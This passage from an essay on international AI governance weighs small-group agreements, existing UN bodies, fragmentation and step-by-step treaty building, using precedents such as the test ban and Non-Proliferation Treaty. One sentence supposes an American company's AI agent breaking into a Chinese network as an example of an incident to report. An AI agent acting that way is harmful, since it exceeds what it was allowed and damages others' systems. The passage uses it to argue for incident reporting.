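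**Depth.** The Paris climate agreement of 2015 is better evidence for that claim. According to Cihon and colleagues, the negotiators kept its legal obligations few so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The other countries accepted a weaker treaty to keep the United States in, but it left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

This example is also a problem for the small-group argument. Negotiators weakened the agreement to accommodate the United States, which any useful agreement on frontier AI has to include. Leaving out 190 other countries removes many possible objections but not the hardest one, and even two countries can agree quickly only if they want the same thing.

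The advisory body describes an encouraging case in which many countries later joined an effort started by a few. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. It has no treaty, but its members review one another's laws, and countries that fall short damage their reputations, which makes banks wary of them. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to its standards.

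But most of them had no part in writing the original standards, and many joined because staying out was expensive. Latecomers generally have to accept the founders' terms. China applied in 1986 to return to the world trade system and did not get in until 2001. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* anticipates that states with particular leverage over AI may later join the United States and China on its governing council, but those two would decide which states and when. States such as India might prefer to stay out.

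### Economy

The case for using an existing body is the most practical of the four:

1. Existing bodies already have staff, procedures and members.
2. Using them costs less money and time than founding something new.
3. A norm would work about as well there as in a new body.

The first two premises are mostly right. The advisory body preferred an office inside the UN partly because funding and administrative arrangements were already in place. Cihon and colleagues add that every separate organisation would have to hire its own machine-learning experts, who are scarce. Founding a body also takes time. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

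One objection is that existing UN staff specialize in other subjects. A lawyer who has spent twenty years on landmines can draft a definition of an autonomous weapon but can't evaluate a frontier model. The UN has also been cutting posts since 2025 because members pay their dues late or not at all, so existing offices may have no staff to spare. Still, an existing body only needs to hire experts, while a new one also needs a building, a budget and members.

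The third premise is more problematic because a norm is bound by the scope and decision rule of the body that adopts it. The CCW requires consensus, so most of its parties wanted treaty negotiations in November 2026 but could not start them. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance can't discuss military uses. A government that objects to a norm might therefore recommend an existing body because the norm will make no progress there.

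Parties to an existing treaty can extend it beyond its original purpose. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, and it encouraged industry to replace the worst chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These do almost no harm to ozone but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Although they fell outside the treaty's purpose, its parties amended it in 2016 to reduce them, because it already had a fund, trade rules and a good record. But the amendment came seven years after the first proposals, and all the great powers eventually supported it. That pace may be too slow for frontier AI, and similar support from the great powers seems unlikely.

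### Binding rules and softer ones

The argument about cost also depends on what kind of norm governments want. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) builds on work published in 2000 by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who judge a rule by whether it is binding, how precise it is, and whether it gives an outside body the power to interpret and apply it. "Hard" law scores highly on all three, while "soft" law is weaker on at least one.

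This is more informative than asking only whether a text is a treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding but leaves a lot to each member's discretion. The Assembly's resolution on nuclear command states its aims quite clearly, but it is not binding, and nobody monitors compliance. The draft superintelligence treaty would be hard in all three ways, which helps explain why no government has proposed it.

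In Abbott and Snidal's account, hard law is better suited to problems where cooperation is valuable and cheating is tempting. Soft law is better where the facts are uncertain, many parties are involved or states guard their sovereignty closely. Frontier AI has all of these features, so the theory supports both hard and soft law.

One option is to make some norms binding and leave others non-binding. A ban on AI help with biological weapons could be binding, because its purpose will not change with the next model. Methods for testing models could stay non-binding, so that experts can revise them every few months. The General Assembly is already fairly well suited to handling the testing methods, but it can't make the ban binding without a treaty, which would lose most of the saving that made an existing body attractive.

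### Fragmentation

The last argument for the UN is about the harm that separate forums can do:

1. Many bodies now make rules for AI, with different members and aims.
2. States and companies can choose the body with the weakest rules.
3. A central body would prevent this.

Nobody seriously disputes that many bodies now work on AI governance. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes rapid growth in partly overlapping institutions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that "small cliques" are writing exclusive rules and calls for putting the UN at the core. China says much the same, although it has added a body of its own, WAICO.

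These bodies also differ in purpose. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) scored fifteen AI initiatives by adding up each one's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the UN's panel and Dialogue 0, and WAICO +2. The bodies that admit only states with shared values were also the ones that stressed rights and safety.

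The researchers, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chose the fifteen cases themselves and scored WAICO from its plans, before countries had signed its founding agreement. The score also combines safety with rights, so it can't show whether a country that dislikes Western language on human rights would also refuse to test its models for dangerous abilities.

States can take an issue to the weakest available forum, a practice scholars call forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues give the example of patents and copyright. Developing countries wanted to discuss these in UNCTAD, where they had influence, but richer countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, where they got the rules they preferred. Powerful states are usually best at this, and the United States has led most of the successful moves.

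But a rival forum can also break a deadlock, as happened with the landmine treaty and, on a smaller scale, with AI. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the United States rejected it at the G7 the next year. The two countries then took the idea to the OECD, and it became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. This got around the US veto but narrowed the membership, because the partnership admits only countries that share its values.

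Shaffer and Pollack explain that binding and non-binding rules tend to build on each other when powerful states agree. Rival forums do harm when those states disagree, because each side then uses rules from one forum to undermine those from another. In their main example, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 that the EU was blocking imports of genetically modified food. The EU pointed to a newer environmental treaty that allowed more caution, but the United States had never joined it, and the judges declined to apply it.

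Something similar could happen with AI. If the Assembly adopts the Russian text that its committee approved in November 2026, a government that refuses outside testing could answer the Paris Call by citing the text's passage on "digital sovereignty". Neither text is binding, so no court would settle the dispute. Because the great powers disagree deeply about AI, norms on frontier models are more likely to conflict in this way, while rules against terrorist use have a better chance of reinforcing one another.

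Cihon and colleagues are cautious about the third premise, that a central institution would fix fragmentation. Such an institution can prevent duplication and contradiction, but companies can lobby it more cheaply because they have only one target. It may also not adapt, and if it failed, it would discredit later attempts. A fragmented system would fail as completely only if all its parts failed at once. They conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, but a well-designed one with a manageable subject could be better.

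More recent work is more favourable to fragmentation. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) favours expanding the existing range of institutions over consolidating them. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* reports a follow-up argument that separate rules can stay coherent if they connect well. For instance, a company's report under the G7's voluntary code on AI could also help it meet transparency duties under EU law. Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) finds that regional forums representing 62 per cent of the world economy are taking flexible routes to shared safety outcomes.

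These replies are convincing for ordinary commercial AI, where regions can reasonably want different rules, but less so for peace norms. Compatible reporting forms save a company some work. However, links between forums will not help if one forum limits a dangerous capability and the country developing it belongs only to another.

The difficulty may lie in the interests of powerful states rather than in institutional structure. Cihon and colleagues note that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund became powerful central institutions with strong American support, and may simply have given American power an institutional form. Moving AI norms into one UN body would not make the United States and China agree on what those norms should require.

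### Starting narrow and widening later

Many people who accept parts of several arguments want to combine a standalone agreement with the UN. A few states would first make a narrow agreement, and the UN would later help extend it to all states. Abbott and Snidal describe such pathways in general terms. Governments can start with a small membership and expand it, or start with a vague framework and fill in the details.

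The favourite precedent is the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958 but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests from the proposal and finished the treaty in about ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and needed no inspectors because each country could detect such explosions from a distance. Other states could join within a week of the first signing, and about a hundred had signed by the time the treaty entered into force that October.

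The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it, but they negotiated in an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva that reported to the UN. States without nuclear weapons used that forum to obtain concessions in return for forgoing them, and regular reviews of the treaty. The General Assembly commended the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty entered into force in 1970.

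This history supports sequencing less strongly than its advocates suggest. The Assembly had unanimously called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, two years before the test ban, so the UN was involved from the start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also a separate text with a different purpose, not a wider version of the test ban. The test ban probably helped because it showed that the two rivals could keep a deal.

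The comparison with AI has other limits. Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas Washington and Beijing each want to beat the other at AI. The advisory body adds that nuclear technology depends on specific materials, mostly under state control, while AI spreads across industry and the military. It also says that AI weapons will not be expensive to build or difficult to hide. This is persuasive for drones but less so for training frontier models, which still requires very large data centres.

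The slow pace of treaty-making is probably the most serious constraint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect almost seven years after the test ban was signed. If training efficiency improved sixfold every year for seven years, developers could reach the original capability with about one 280,000th of the computing (6⁷). Few people would expect exactly that rate to last another seven years, but even three years of it would make most fixed computing limits badly outdated.

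For AI, the sequence would have to start with something that both sides want and can check for themselves, as the test ban did. Reporting serious incidents to each other is a good candidate. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese network, China will often discover the breach and will know whether the US government reported it. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 could become that first step if they define what counts as an incident and make reporting mandatory. Other states could then adopt the same definition, and the General Assembly could endorse it by majority vote.

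*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a longer series of steps. An international agency would grow out of early tests of frontier models, a network of national AI safety institutes, and safeguards that governments develop at AI summits. An agreement on secure chips, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would eventually reinforce the agency's safeguards.

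A plan with many small steps gives each new government several chances to stop, and parts of this one have already weakened. Chesterman recounts that by 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed their safety institutes, and the Paris summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title.

States may also never move beyond a limited first agreement. In the 1963 treaty, the three founders declared that they wanted to end all nuclear tests, but they kept testing underground and gave themselves a veto over amendments. When other parties tried in 1991 to turn the treaty into a complete ban, the United States and the United Kingdom opposed it. India then blocked a new text in Geneva in 1996, and supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The 1996 treaty is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and several have refused.

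Founders of a narrow AI agreement could avoid some of this by fixing a date for the next negotiation, letting new members vote on amendments, and not making the wider treaty depend on every important state. The last would be hard for a cap on frontier AI, which needs both the United States and China.
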